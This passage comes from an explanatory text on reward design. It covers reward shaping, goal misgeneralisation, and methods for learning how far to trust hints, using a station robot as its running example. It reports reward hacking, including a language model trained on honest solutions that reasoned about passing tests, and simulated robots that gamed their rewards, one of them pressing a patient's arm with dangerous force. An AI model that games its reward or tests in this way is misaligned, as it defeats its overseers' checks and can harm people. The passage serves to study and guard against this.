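Both readings assume that the robot pursues some estimate of what its reward specifies. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this is usually the wrong way to think about agents that learn by policy gradient. In such an agent, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a can. If the robot was attending to the rubbish, training strengthens its habits of recognising, grasping and binning rubbish. It may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it has no habit of aiming at the button because doing so has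 never led to a reward.

Turner answers two common arguments that training must produce agents that want reward. The first is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. But evolution selected for leaving descendants, and it produced people who mostly want other things. The second relies on theorems that learning converges to the best policy. These theorems require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

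The argument doesn't cover every kind of agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms aim at reward. The planner in Foraging clearly aimed at reward. Turner also hadn't analysed language models, which are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning starts. That later training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that a new robot wouldn't have.

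For a policy-gradient robot in the station, this reading leads to a different prediction from the literal one. The robot never dropped and re-collected litter in the test hall, so training never strengthened that routine. With the new gripper, it will probably keep using the bins, at least at first. If it keeps learning and happens to drop something, the next pickup earns 0.2, which makes dropping a little more likely. So whether the flaw in the bonus matters depends on how much the robot explores and whether it keeps learning.

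*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a similar dilemma for agents that judge plans with a learned value function. If training continues for long enough, the value function fits the reward closely, including the reward's mistakes. If training stops early, the agent keeps an approximation that depends on the order of its experiences. Byrnes illustrates the gap between reward and value with people who never try an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their reward system would respond strongly to it. Most people would call this wise, but it would be a failure to a programmer who wanted the agent to follow its reward.

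### A correct reward can teach the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training reward expressed. This can happen even when the reward is correct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which the agent does well on a reward that differs from the true one.

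*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Collecting the coin and reaching that place had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a second experiment that is closer to the problem of hints. Agents used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to take every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. They had come to treat a means as an end even though the reward gave no value to keys, so a designer who removes every hint can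 still end up with this problem.

One remedy is to train in environments where the means doesn't lead to the end. But if such environments are rare, they may have little effect. Suppose a coin worth 1 is in an unusual place in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the usual place loses only 0.001 in average reward, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best average could produce it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging the agent by the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. By that measure, the agent in this example falls short by the full value of the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible with approximate training for the best average but not with approximate training on the worst shortfall. In its grid worlds, methods that train on the worst shortfall were more robust, though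 they didn't always find the policy that minimises it.

Azarbal reports in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) that training a language model only on honest solutions to coding problems can still make it more likely to cheat. The model first wrote its solutions under one prompt and was then trained to produce the same text under another. Although the final answers were honest, the model stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% of its written reasoning. A likely explanation is that training strengthened the reasoning along with the answers, which fits Turner's account of what rewards do. The experiment trained the model directly on its text rather than with a reward, so it supports that account only by analogy.

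For the station robot, the designer could include halls where some bins are full, so that picking up litter doesn't always lead to binning it. This would help with either kind of error by showing the designer what the robot is really pursuing.

### Keeping the hint apart from the objective

If a hint can mislead the agent, a program could learn how far to trust it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, give the agent the reward

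a(s, action) + b(s) × true reward + c(s) × hint

where a, b and c are functions that the program learns. In an inner loop, the agent trains on this reward until its policy settles. In an outer loop, the program measures how much *true* reward the settled policy earns, and adjusts the three functions to increase it. It also prefers rewards that work with a low discount factor, because a short-sighted agent can do well only if its rewards quickly show which actions are good.

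To adjust the functions, the program needs to know how they affect the settled policy. Earlier methods tracked one or a few updates. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that a settled policy has an average update of zero. If D is that update, θ a policy parameter and φ a parameter of the reward, then a small change in φ must move θ just enough to keep D at zero:

slope of θ with respect to φ = −(slope of D with respect to φ) / (slope of D with respect to θ)

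With many parameters, the division becomes a matrix inverse, which the program approximates.

Experiments tested good and bad hints in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, and in Mountain Car, where 1 is about the best score. The CartPole hints rewarded the agent for copying either a good policy or a bad one.

| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, hint for speed |
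|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the weights slightly reduced performance when the CartPole hint was good and kept the agent from failing when the hint was bad. The last row isn't a fair test of potentials, because most of these hints depended on the agent's action, which the original theorem doesn't allow. In a grid where the designer gave a reward of 50 for entering the central cell and 100 for reaching the goal, the program learned to turn the bonus for the centre into a penalty.

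The method needs a measurable true reward and an agent that earns it often enough for the outer loop to learn. The agent may earn it too rarely on the hardest tasks, where hints are most useful. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a language model rewarded only for the final outcome got no learning signal on 137 of 150 training steps, and its score fell from 0.731 to 0.714. With an exact reward for its reasoning steps, the score rose to 0.871.

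The outer loop also exploits any mistake in how the designer measures success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested Eureka and similar systems, in which a language model writes and revises the reward. On simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that scored about as well at walking and crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

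A learned combination of hint and true reward is also fitted to the agent that trained on it. Booth and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards carried over poorly between settings, so a designer who changes the algorithm should run the outer loop again.

There are simpler ways to stop a hint from becoming a permanent part of the objective:

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
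| Fade the bonus to zero | Enough exploration after the bonus has gone | Agents with lasting limits, like the forgetful forager; agents with fixed habits |
| Demonstrations | Someone who can do the task, ideally with the robot's own controls | New controls; mistakes in the demonstrations |
| A world model | Time to plan, and a model that can represent the task | Wrong predictions, as in Foraging |
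| Initial values | A table, or a network that has already learned the values | Long periods without reward, when the agent unlearns them |

Fading out a bonus is harder than it looks, because changing the reward doesn't immediately change what the agent has learned. In the one-parameter policy used earlier to explain meta-gradients, the average update is proportional in size to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two actions. If the station robot drops litter with probability 0.99 by the time the bonus ends, this factor is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an undecided robot, so it will unlearn the habit about 25 times more slowly at first. The designer should start fading the bonus as soon as the robot reaches bins regularly, before it can settle into a bad routine.

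Demonstrations suit this robot better, because station staff can easily steer it to some litter and then to a bin. After training on a few such runs, the robot would reach bins often enough to learn from the true reward alone. Dropping litter would earn nothing after the change of gripper, so further training would not encourage the robot to do it. This approach works here only because people can already do the job and count what ends up in the bins.
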